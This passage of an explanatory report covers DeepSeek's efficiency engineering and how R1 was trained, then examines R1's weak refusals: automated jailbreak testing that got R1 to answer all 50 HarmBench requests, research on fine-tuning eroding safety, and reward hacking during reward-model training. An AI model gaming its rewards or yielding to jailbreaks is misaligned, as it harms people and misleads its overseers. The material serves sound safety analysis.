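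This total can be used to check DeepSeek's account of the training run. Zhao and colleagues report that each H800 performed about 385 trillion useful operations per second, 39 percent of its peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 2,048 chips would need about 54 days for 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The 2,664,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for pre-training also come to 54 days on that many chips. All of these numbers come from the company, so the match isn't independent proof, but it means that V3's final training run can be explained without hidden chips.

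### Latent attention

Each time a model generates a token, its attention layers use information from all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, the software stores two vectors for each earlier token in every layer: a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is, and a value, which carries its information. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token. In long conversations, the chip can spend more time reading the cache than doing arithmetic.

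Attention runs in many parallel copies called heads. V3 has 128 heads, and in standard attention each would have its own key and value of 128 numbers. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which it had already used in V2, stores a compressed version instead. The model multiplies the token's vector h, which has 7,168 numbers, by a learned matrix W to get a much shorter vector c:

c = Wh, where c has 512 numbers.

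The software stores c and discards the full keys and values. To compute attention, the model rebuilds them for all 128 heads by multiplying c by other learned matrices. The software also stores a separate key of 64 numbers, shared by all heads, that encodes the token's position in the text.

The dimensions in the V3 report are enough to work out the saving. Each number takes two bytes in 16-bit format:

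- Standard attention: 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per layer. Over 61 layers, this comes to about 4 megabytes per token.
- Latent attention: 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per layer. Over 61 layers, this comes to 70,272 bytes, or about 70 kilobytes per token.

Latent attention therefore makes the cache 57 times smaller. That overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because other developers had also stopped using standard attention. In Llama 3.1 and in Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, groups of heads share the same keys and values. Compared with these models, V3's cache is five to seven times smaller:

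| Model and method | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| V3 with standard attention (calculated) | 4 MB | 400 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B, shared keys and values | 516 KB | 52 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B, shared keys and values | 328 KB | 33 GB |
| V3 with latent attention | 70 KB | 7 GB |

Compressing the cache requires some extra arithmetic to rebuild the keys and values, and it risks losing information. DeepSeek reports quality comparable to that of standard attention. The technique has little to do with the export controls, since a smaller cache lets any chip serve more users at once. It is especially useful for reasoning models like R1, which generate thousands of tokens before they answer.

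### Training with 8-bit numbers

Most developers trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and in theory double the speed. But they are less precise, because an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values.

Software normally scales a whole table of numbers together to fit the available range. If one number is a thousand times larger than the rest, the scale that fits it pushes the others towards zero. DeepSeek instead used a separate scale for each group of 128 numbers in the data flowing through the model, and for each 128-by-128 block of weights. A single extreme value then affects only its own group.

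When an H800 chip multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds up the results, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused a maximum error of nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. DeepSeek also kept higher precision for the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router.

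To test whether 8-bit numbers reduced quality, DeepSeek trained models of two sizes, about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, on roughly a trillion tokens with each of the 8-bit and 16-bit formats. The training error with 8-bit numbers stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result, a difference DeepSeek attributes to normal random variation. The drawback was mainly the extra engineering effort, though converting numbers between formats also took some time.

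Any owner of H100s could have benefited from the same method, because the H100 and H800 are from the same generation and both support 8-bit arithmetic. The method also helped with the H800's particular weakness, since sending data to the experts in 8-bit form halves the traffic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips directly support scaling in small groups, so an American company with the newest hardware would need less custom software for the same method.

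DeepSeek now stores the expert weights of its V4 models as 4-bit numbers, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). On existing chips, this saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic.

### Predicting two tokens at a time

V3 has an extra module that predicts the token after the next one. The module is a single layer that combines the main model's internal state with the next token. During training, it gives the model more to learn from each position in the text. DeepSeek adapted the idea from a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues and found that it improved V3's benchmark results.

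The module can also speed up text generation. It predicts one token ahead, and the main model checks the prediction while producing its own next token. If the prediction is correct, the model produces two tokens in one step. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90 percent of the predictions are correct, which lets V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast.

That figure measures the speed a single user sees. Checking guesses takes computing power, some of which is wasted when a guess is wrong, so a busy cluster's total output falls slightly. Training the extra layer also takes some computing power. The technique doesn't depend on the H800, and any developer could use it.

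### Traffic between chips

Mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but requires chips to exchange more data. When training V3, DeepSeek spread the 256 experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight machines. Each token's data had to travel to the chips holding its eight chosen experts, and the results had to travel back. This communication took about as long as the arithmetic, so if the chips had done one after the other, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

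DeepSeek wrote scheduling software called DualPipe so that chips could calculate while data moved between them. It divides V3's layers into 16 stages on different chips. Each batch of text passes through the stages twice, once forward to make predictions and once backward to work out corrections. DualPipe feeds in batches from both ends and pairs the forward work on one batch with the backward work on another, so the chips can calculate with one batch while data from the other is travelling.

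This method lets nearly all of the communication happen during computation, but each chip has to hold two copies of its share of the parameters, and 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 handle communication instead of arithmetic. Some chips also sit idle while the assembly line fills and empties, which took about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step, according to Zhao and colleagues.

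DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four machines. In its cluster, chips in the same machine exchange data at about 160 gigabytes per second, while the network between machines provides 50 gigabytes per second per chip. The software therefore sends a token to each machine only once and lets the chips inside pass it on. Sending time is proportional to the number of machines the token must reach. The router ranks machines by their two highest expert scores, picks the top four, and chooses all eight experts from those.

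Without the limit, a token might have to go to all eight machines, so the rule halves the traffic in the worst case. If the router picked experts at random, a token would need 5.3 machines on average, so the typical saving would be closer to a quarter. The drawback is that the router sometimes has to pass over a high-scoring expert because using it would exceed the limit on machines.

People attribute this communication work to the export controls more often than any other part of DeepSeek's engineering. Zhao and colleagues' account of it as a response to the H800's limits is only partly convincing, because the H800's weakness is in the links inside a machine, while the four-machine rule and much of DualPipe deal with the even slower network between machines. On H100s with the same network cards, the difference in speed between the two kinds of link would be larger, so limiting traffic between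 machines would still help.

DeepSeek's clearest response to the controls was to avoid tensor parallelism in training, because the H800's links were too slow for it. This common technique splits each calculation across several chips and requires very fast links inside a machine. Without it, each chip has to hold more of the model's data. DeepSeek's engineers made room by recalculating some intermediate results when needed instead of storing them, and by moving other data to the machine's ordinary memory. An American team with H100s could have skipped much of this work.

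The shortage of chips also limited the size of the cluster. DeepSeek had designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips and cost a little over half as much per chip as a conventional design for larger clusters. Zhao and colleagues write that the cluster ended up with just over 2,000 chips because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

V4 no longer has the four-machine limit. DeepSeek now divides the experts into small groups and starts calculating with one group while data for the next is still arriving. With this technique, the model ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it did on strong software without it, and nearly twice as fast in some cases where quick responses matter. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips, so it is also useful for the company's move to Huawei hardware.

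The V4 report also calculates how fast the links need to be. Sending one token to one expert and back takes 3h bytes, where h is the length of the token's vector. The expert then performs 6hd operations, where d is its internal width, which is 3,072 in V4 Pro. The ratio is

6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte.

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second therefore needs links of about 163 gigabytes per second to keep communication from delaying computation. DeepSeek advises chipmakers that links faster than this bring little extra benefit. If the calculation is right, a rule that restricts link speed but allows high processing power, like the American one of 2022, does much less to slow down models of this design than regulators presumably intended.

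### Reading less of a long text

Standard attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares each token with every earlier one. Doubling the length L of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Latent attention reduces the memory needed, but the number of comparisons still grows with L².

V3.2 reduces the number of comparisons with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small component called the lightning indexer, which needs little compute, first scores every earlier token for relevance to the current one. Full attention then compares the current token with only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. The compute for full attention therefore grows with L × 2,048 instead of L², where L is the number of tokens in the text. At the end of a 128K-token text, the longest V3.2 can handle, full attention covers only one in 64 earlier tokens.

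DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model, V3.1, in two steps described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which tokens full attention would weight most heavily. Then it trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 944 billion tokens, about 6 percent of the amount used to train V3. At V3's average rate, this second step would have taken roughly 170,000 GPU-hours, and probably more because long texts need more computing per token.

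Quality does not seem to have dropped. An experimental version of V3.2 scored about the same as V3.1 when users compared answers on the public website ChatbotArena, and four points higher on an independent test with long documents. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its computation continues to grow with L². *IndexCache* (2026) notes that this becomes a significant part of the total for long texts, and proposes sharing one indexer's choices between several layers.

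V4 combines selection with compression, using two kinds of attention in alternating layers. In one kind, the model merges small groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries and then selects the most relevant entries, as V3.2 does with tokens. In the other, it merges much larger groups and reads all the resulting entries. Both kinds also read the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these usually matter most for the next word. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), V4 Flash selects 512 entries in 21 of its layers and merges every 128 tokens into one entry in 20 others. For a text of a million tokens, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 merged entries.

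DeepSeek estimates the savings for a text of a million tokens:

| Model | Computing per new token, compared with V3.2 | KV cache, compared with V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | 27% | 10% |
| V4 Flash | 10% | 7% |

These savings are large, especially for V4 Pro, which uses more active parameters than V3.2, but they describe the most favourable case. V3.2 only accepts texts up to 128K tokens, so its figures for texts eight times that length are calculated. The savings are smaller for short questions, where attention accounts for much less of the computation.

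Compression also complicates the software. V4 needs several kinds of cache with different rules, and each compressed entry depends on the exact sequence of tokens that went into it. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) explains that this causes problems for systems that speed up text generation by exploring several possible continuations at once, because each continuation must keep a consistent compressed history.

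Sparse attention would save computing power on any hardware, and it doesn't depend on DeepSeek's other designs. For *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026), researchers trained a similar indexer into four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of which uses latent attention. But the savings matter more to DeepSeek than to a company with plenty of chips, because DeepSeek has had trouble finding enough capacity to serve its users. They also make it affordable to run agents, which build up very long histories as they work.

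### Compared with progress elsewhere

The computing needed for a given level of ability was already falling quickly across the industry, so part of DeepSeek's saving was to be expected. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in January 2025 that better methods were cutting the cost about fourfold a year. He had an interest in playing down DeepSeek's achievement, but his guess gives a rough standard for comparison.

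At that rate, costs would halve in six months. V3 was several times cheaper to train than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out six months earlier, so it was ahead of the trend if the gap is measured by release dates. Its lead over the trend shrinks if Anthropic finished training Sonnet well before releasing it. V3's elevenfold saving over Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before it, is far ahead of the trend. But Llama was easy to beat on efficiency because Meta had chosen a dense design when mixture of experts was already well known.

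Most of the individual ideas were also older than V3. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* concludes, with hindsight, that V3's architecture was not a surprise. DeepSeek's achievement was to make many known or recent techniques work together in a very large model. It tested each one on smaller models before combining them in a single full-size run, and it reports that it never had to restart V3's training from an earlier point.

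Using the same formula, V4 Flash took 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion operations to pre-train, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴. That is a quarter less than V3, but its base version beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's internal tests. V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴, three times as much as V3. DeepSeek has therefore used its methods both to train models with less computing and to train larger ones. The comparison is too rough to show whether it kept up with a fourfold improvement each year, since nobody has measured how much extra computing the difference in quality is equivalent to.

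DeepSeek has also started to use far more computing power for post-training. This stage took less than 0.2 percent of the total for V3, but for V3.2 it took more than 10 percent as much as pre-training. DeepSeek said that developers of open models had put too little computing power into post-training, which limited the models' performance on hard tasks. By late 2025, DeepSeek had computing power to spare for this stage and could have used some of it to train stronger refusals.

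## How R1 was trained to reason, and where safety training came in

DeepSeek taught R1 to reason mainly by trial and error. The model attempted problems with known answers, and the training software reinforced whatever had led it to a correct answer. Training to avoid harmful answers came in the last of four stages.

### Learning from a group of answers

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. DeepSeek's method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a small mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and works in four steps:

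1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 for the mathematics model and 16 for R1.
2. Each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. For the mathematics model, a second model judged the answers. For R1's reasoning problems, DeepSeek used simple rules, such as 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The software compares each reward with the group's average to get the answer's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards.
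4. It adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The advantages are:

- right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

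A rare success on a hard question therefore has a strong effect. If three of the four answers were right, each right answer would get only +0.58, and the wrong one would get −1.73. If all four were right or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a paper on teaching reasoning through mathematics first, uses a variant of the method that discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong.

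The full objective also limits how far the model can move:

J = average of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function removes any further gain from raising a good answer's probability once ρᵢ exceeds 1 + ε. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for that distance.

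DeepSeek set both limits very loosely for R1. In the first round of reinforcement learning, ε was 10, so the cap only applied once a good answer had become more than eleven times as likely. The penalty β was 0.001, compared with 0.04 for the mathematics model, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model. These settings let a model change enough to develop long chains of reasoning, but they do little to preserve behaviour that the rewards don't measure, which could include refusals.

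### What the method saves

The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs an additional network called a value model, which predicts the reward an unfinished answer will eventually get. The actual reward is then compared with that prediction. A value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so GRPO saves memory and computing power by using the group's average for the comparison instead.

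Value models are also hard to train for long reasoning. The reasoning model may make a mistake early in its answer and correct it thousands of tokens later, so the final reward is hard to predict from the first part of the answer.

The supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) compares PPO and GRPO on a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings, but came close to GRPO after DeepSeek tuned one of them. GRPO's main benefit is therefore that it needs fewer computing resources. It reinforces whatever the rewards favour, whether that is refusals or correct sums.

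### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only been pre-trained. Developers normally begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human examples would limit the kinds of reasoning the model could find. It called the resulting model R1-Zero.

The training problems came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and software could check all the answers, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running a program on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. A second reward encouraged the model to mark where its reasoning began and ended.

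DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for these problems. A model in training can exploit a reward model's flaws by finding answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's main paper on the model. The model's answers became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent as it checked and revised its work more often.

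R1-Zero was given no worked examples during reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek is partly right to say that the model developed its reasoning by itself. But its base model, V3-Base, had already been pre-trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including step-by-step solutions. Reinforcement learning may have mostly selected and strengthened patterns that were already there. The size of the base model also mattered. DeepSeek had tried the same approach on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and they made no meaningful progress on AIME.

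R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at following ordinary instructions. It also had no training in refusal, because none of its rewards concerned harmful requests.

### The four stages of R1

With R1, DeepSeek tried to turn this method into a usable product. It trained the model by alternating between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table shows the model's scores after each stage on AIME 2024 and on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of how well a model answers general requests. R1-Zero had scored 77.9 percent on AIME and 24.7 percent on AlpacaEval.

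| Stage | Training data or rewards | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First fine-tuning | Thousands of readable worked solutions | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| 2. First reinforcement learning | Rules for correct answers, format and consistent language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| 3. Second fine-tuning | About 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| 4. Final reinforcement learning | The same kinds of rules, then also helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8% | 87.6% |

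For the first stage, DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve several thousand problems and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. The main purpose was to make the product more pleasant to use. DeepSeek warns that the frequent use of "I" in the model's reasoning may make users trust it more than they should.

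In the second stage, DeepSeek again trained the model on problems with checkable answers. To stop it from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced the model's performance on programming problems, but DeepSeek kept the reward because it made the text easier to read.

For the third stage, DeepSeek had the second-stage model answer each of a large set of problems several times and kept only the correct answers, which gave it about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came partly from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. DeepSeek states in the *Nature* supplement that it fine-tuned V3-Base in both the first and third stages. If so, the earlier training affected the third-stage model only through the examples. *Reinforcement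 Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, instead describes the third stage as further fine-tuning of the second-stage model.

### Where harmlessness came in

DeepSeek first mentions harmlessness in its description of the fourth training stage. The V3 data reused in the third stage may have included some refusals, since DeepSeek says it builds special safety data for post-training, but the paper lists no safety category among the 800,000 examples.

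The fourth stage lasted 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, DeepSeek used only reasoning problems, scored by rules. It added general requests and rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness in the last 400. The harmlessness reward came from a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under DeepSeek's own guidelines. The safety model scored R1's reasoning as well as its final answer, since harmful details can appear in either. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer.

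DeepSeek had 12,000 questions for harmlessness training, but R1 probably practised on far fewer. If this stage used 32 questions per step, as the earlier one did, the last 400 steps covered 12,800 questions of all kinds. Harmlessness questions made up roughly 7 or 8 percent of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning questions, so if the software drew questions in proportion, R1 saw about 1,000 of them and wrote 16 answers to each. This is a rough estimate, because DeepSeek has not published the actual mix.

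A short training stage can still change a model a great deal. R1's AlpacaEval score rose by 25 points in the fourth stage, and DeepSeek attributes most of that stage's benefit to better handling of general requests. A thousand well-chosen questions might have taught R1 to refuse plain harmful requests fairly reliably. Resisting jailbreaks is harder because the training has to cover many ways to disguise the same request. The paper describes the 12,000 questions only as a test of harmlessness and does not state how many were jailbreaks.

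DeepSeek kept this part short because of reward hacking. In a trial with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising over about 700 steps while the trained model's results on programming problems got worse. According to the survey, DeepSeek could likewise introduce learned preference rewards only once the model's reasoning was well established.

This is a reasonable explanation for using learned rewards sparingly, but not for weak refusals. DeepSeek documented the problem for helpfulness, not for harmlessness. It could also have put many more refusals into the 800,000 fine-tuning examples, where the model imitates good answers and has no reward to exploit. The training record is therefore consistent with DeepSeek having prioritized reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the reason was haste, a different standard of safety or neglect.

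### What the training cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same number for about 80 hours. At the same notional rent of 2 dollars per GPU-hour that it used for V3, the cost was:

| Part of the work | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

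This is about 5 percent of V3's cost by the same calculation. The figure excludes the cost of V3, the salaries of researchers and annotators, and preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on its older A100 chips.

R1-Zero's training took about 10 GPU-hours per step, which gives a rough estimate of what safety training cost. At that rate, the last 400 steps of the fourth stage took around 4,000 GPU-hours, or $8,000, and harmlessness questions accounted for only a fraction of that. DeepSeek could have run those 400 steps several times for less than it spent on R1-Zero.

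Computing power may still have mattered indirectly. DeepSeek says it avoided using reward models to train reasoning partly because retraining them to keep up with reward hacking takes substantial computing resources.

### Whether reasoning training wears down refusals

Any further training can weaken a model's refusals, because it changes the same parameters that produce them. A model trained on thousands of examples in which the right response is to do as the user asks may become more likely to comply in general, even if none of the examples are harmful.

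Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned a small chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.3 percent to about 16 percent. The experiment cleanly compares the same model before and after fine-tuning, but it did not test reinforcement learning on mathematics.

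In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that a version of Llama trained on R1's reasoning was less safe than the chat model it came from. They also found more harmful material in the reasoning than in the final answers. A model can work out a dangerous procedure in detail before refusing to give it, so a user who can read the reasoning still gets the information.

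R1 was trained from V3-Base, which had not been through the training that taught the V3 chat model to refuse. R1 therefore started with few or no refusals for reasoning training to weaken, and the more likely problem is that it never learned enough of them.

V3 and R1 come from the same base model and differ only in post-training. In DeepSeek's own tests without filters, jailbreaks produced unsafe answers from V3 in 36.4 percent of cases and from R1 in 85.9 percent, so R1's post-training left it much easier to jailbreak than V3's did. The comparison can't separate the effects of reasoning training and safety data, because the two models differed in both.

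Later experiments tested whether developers can add safety to a model after it has been trained to reason. Huang, Hu and colleagues found in *Safety Tax* (2025) that training on short, direct refusals made a reasoning model much safer but noticeably worse at reasoning. Training on examples with longer reasoning about safety harmed the model's reasoning less, but also restored less safety. For *RealSafe-R1* (2025), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues had R1 write 15,000 examples of reasoning that ended in a refusal where appropriate, then trained smaller R1 models on them. The models became safer, and the researchers reported no loss of reasoning ability.

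The disagreement matters for the trade-off explanation. If *Safety Tax* is right, a developer trying to match OpenAI on reasoning tests had a reason to limit refusal training, regardless of how many chips it owned. If *RealSafe-R1* is right, DeepSeek could have avoided much of the problem with a dataset about 2 percent the size of the one it used in the third stage. Both papers tested models smaller than R1, so neither shows how the full model would have responded.

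### Cisco's explanation

In January 2025, Cisco's researchers reported that R1 had refused none of their harmful requests. They suggested that its cheap training methods might be the cause, naming reinforcement learning, the model's evaluation of its own reasoning, and distillation. Many news reports repeated the suggestion as if it were a finding.

Cisco inferred a link between DeepSeek's training methods and R1's safety from tests of finished models, and did not train any itself. Testing the idea would require training two versions of one base model with the same safety data, one using DeepSeek's methods and the other using more expensive ones. Nobody appears to have done this at anything like R1's size.

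Cisco's own results indicate that neither a small training budget nor reinforcement learning is enough to explain R1's weak refusals. Llama 3.1 405B, which took far more computing to train than V3, answered 96 percent of the same requests. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the fewest of all the models Cisco tested, though OpenAI had also used large-scale reinforcement learning to train it to reason.

A narrower version of Cisco's idea is more plausible. DeepSeek's rewards for reasoning did not account for safety, its first three training stages included little work on refusals, and the final stage left little time to make up for this. The weakness would then come from what DeepSeek chose to reward, and an expensive training run with the same rewards would probably have had the same problem.

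### From R1 into smaller models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used it to make six smaller reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage.

Distillation worked very well for reasoning. A distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024. The same base model scored only 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. Even the smallest distilled model scored 28.9 percent, three times the score of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

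The distilled models' safety training was weaker by design. DeepSeek only fine-tuned them and left reinforcement learning to other researchers, so they never went through the stage in which R1 learned harmlessness. Their training examples also came from before that stage, so they could not have picked up R1's final safety training from the data either.

The Swiss company LatticeFlow tested two of these models, Distill-Llama-8B and Distill-Qwen-14B, in early 2025. It used COMPL-AI, a set of tests it had developed with two research institutes to check models against the EU's AI Act. The models came last in cybersecurity, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek: Safety questions arise amid Australia ban & EU compliance uncertainty* (2025). Their weaknesses included goal hijacking, where a prompt diverts the model from its assigned task, and prompt leakage, where the model reveals its hidden instructions.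 The models also gave more biased answers than the models they were built from.

LatticeFlow's chief executive, Petar Tsankov, told Capacity that the original models had been secure but "forgot how to actually be secure" because of DeepSeek's fine-tuning. This describes what Qi and colleagues observed well, but it fits the two tested models poorly because DeepSeek built both from base versions of Llama and Qwen, which had not received the safety training of the chat versions. Only the 70-billion-parameter model started from a chat version, so only that model could have lost a full set of refusals.

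Tsankov also said that DeepSeek had focused on capabilities and toxicity and neglected other aspects of safety. LatticeFlow sells compliance testing, so it benefits from such findings. Its tests mostly concern security and bias, and are less informative about whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

### Claims that DeepSeek copied American models

OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek of distilling their models, which both companies' terms of use forbid. If this is true, some of DeepSeek's progress came from other companies' work, and its low training costs understate what it took to develop its models.

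OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Its partner Microsoft had reportedly noticed people linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in late 2024. In a February 2026 memo to American lawmakers, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had bypassed its restrictions by sending requests through third parties that hid their origin. OpenAI has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

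The security company Wallarm jailbroke DeepSeek's chatbot and found references to OpenAI's models in its output about its training. This is weak evidence, because a model can produce such references just from being trained on web pages. DeepSeek acknowledges in the *Nature* supplement that V3-Base's training data included many web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. It says it collected this text through ordinary web crawling and did not deliberately add synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training.

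DeepSeek also told the referees of the *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Two facts support this claim. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so there was little to copy directly. DeepSeek also applied its method to a Qwen mathematics model from August 2024, a month before o1 was released. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose to 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for Qwen's own chat version, so the method can produce gains without examples from o1. DeepSeek could still have used OpenAI's outputs elsewhere, such as in the general fine-tuning data that R1 took over from V3.

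In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, by far the smallest share of the three. It said some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others asked it to grade answers, which would let it serve as a reward model, or to rewrite politically sensitive questions in forms that would pass Chinese censorship.

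Anthropic said it had identified the companies through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and other account data. That is better evidence than a chatbot's description of itself, but Anthropic is a competitor and campaigns for tighter export controls. No independent party has confirmed its findings, and DeepSeek does not appear to have replied in public. Even if the accusation is correct, we can learn little about R1 from it, because R1 came out a year earlier.

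Anthropic also argued that models distilled in this way are likely to lack the original's safeguards. Whether a student model learns the teacher's refusals depends on the training examples. A student trained on a teacher's solutions to mathematics problems sees no refusals. If the examples include harmful requests with well-reasoned refusals, as in *RealSafe-R1*, the student learns to refuse as well. Filters never carry over, because they are not part of the teacher's answers. A developer that distils a leading model for its reasoning therefore has to add most of the safety training itself.

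## What outside testers found in R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and several security companies published test results before the end of that month. University researchers, Anthropic and the American government followed. All of them tested R1 or other DeepSeek models from 2025, so their figures don't describe the V4 models that DeepSeek offers now.

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million records, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*. This failure of ordinary security practice put DeepSeek's users at risk, but it is not evidence about how R1 responds to harmful requests.

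### Fifty out of fifty

On 31 January 2025, a team from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that the networking company Cisco had bought in 2024, published the test of R1 that made headlines. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests in seven categories, which range from chemical weapons and cybercrime to misinformation and copyright violations. For each request, software searched for a jailbreak that would make R1 comply. The team set R1's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero so that others could reproduce the results. Software detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks that seemed to work.

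The software succeeded on all 50 requests, and Cisco wrote that R1 had "failed to block a single harmful prompt". This means that the team found a working jailbreak for every request, not that R1 would answer any harmful question someone typed in. The team did not report how often R1 refused the same requests without a jailbreak, or how many attempts each jailbreak took. The assessment cost less than $50, so an attacker would not have needed much money to do the same.

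The team also attacked OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reported that attacks on o1-preview succeeded for 26 percent of requests, the lowest rate of any model tested. The next lowest rate was 36 percent. Llama's was 96 percent, almost as high as R1's, according to Gizmodo.

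With only 50 requests, chance has a noticeable effect on all of these figures. The last column of the table gives a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published rates. It is roughly the range of true rates that would fit the result.

| Model | Requests answered | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 of 50 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
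| GPT-4o | 43 of 50 | 86% | 73–94% |
| o1-preview | 13 of 50 | 26% | 15–40% |

R1's interval is the easiest to work out. Suppose the attack would succeed on a share p of all requests like these. The chance that it succeeds on 50 in a row is p⁵⁰. If p were 98 percent, a perfect score would still turn up 36 percent of the time, so the result doesn't prove that R1 has no resistance at all. The interval starts at the value of p for which a perfect score has only a 2.5 percent chance:

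p⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929.

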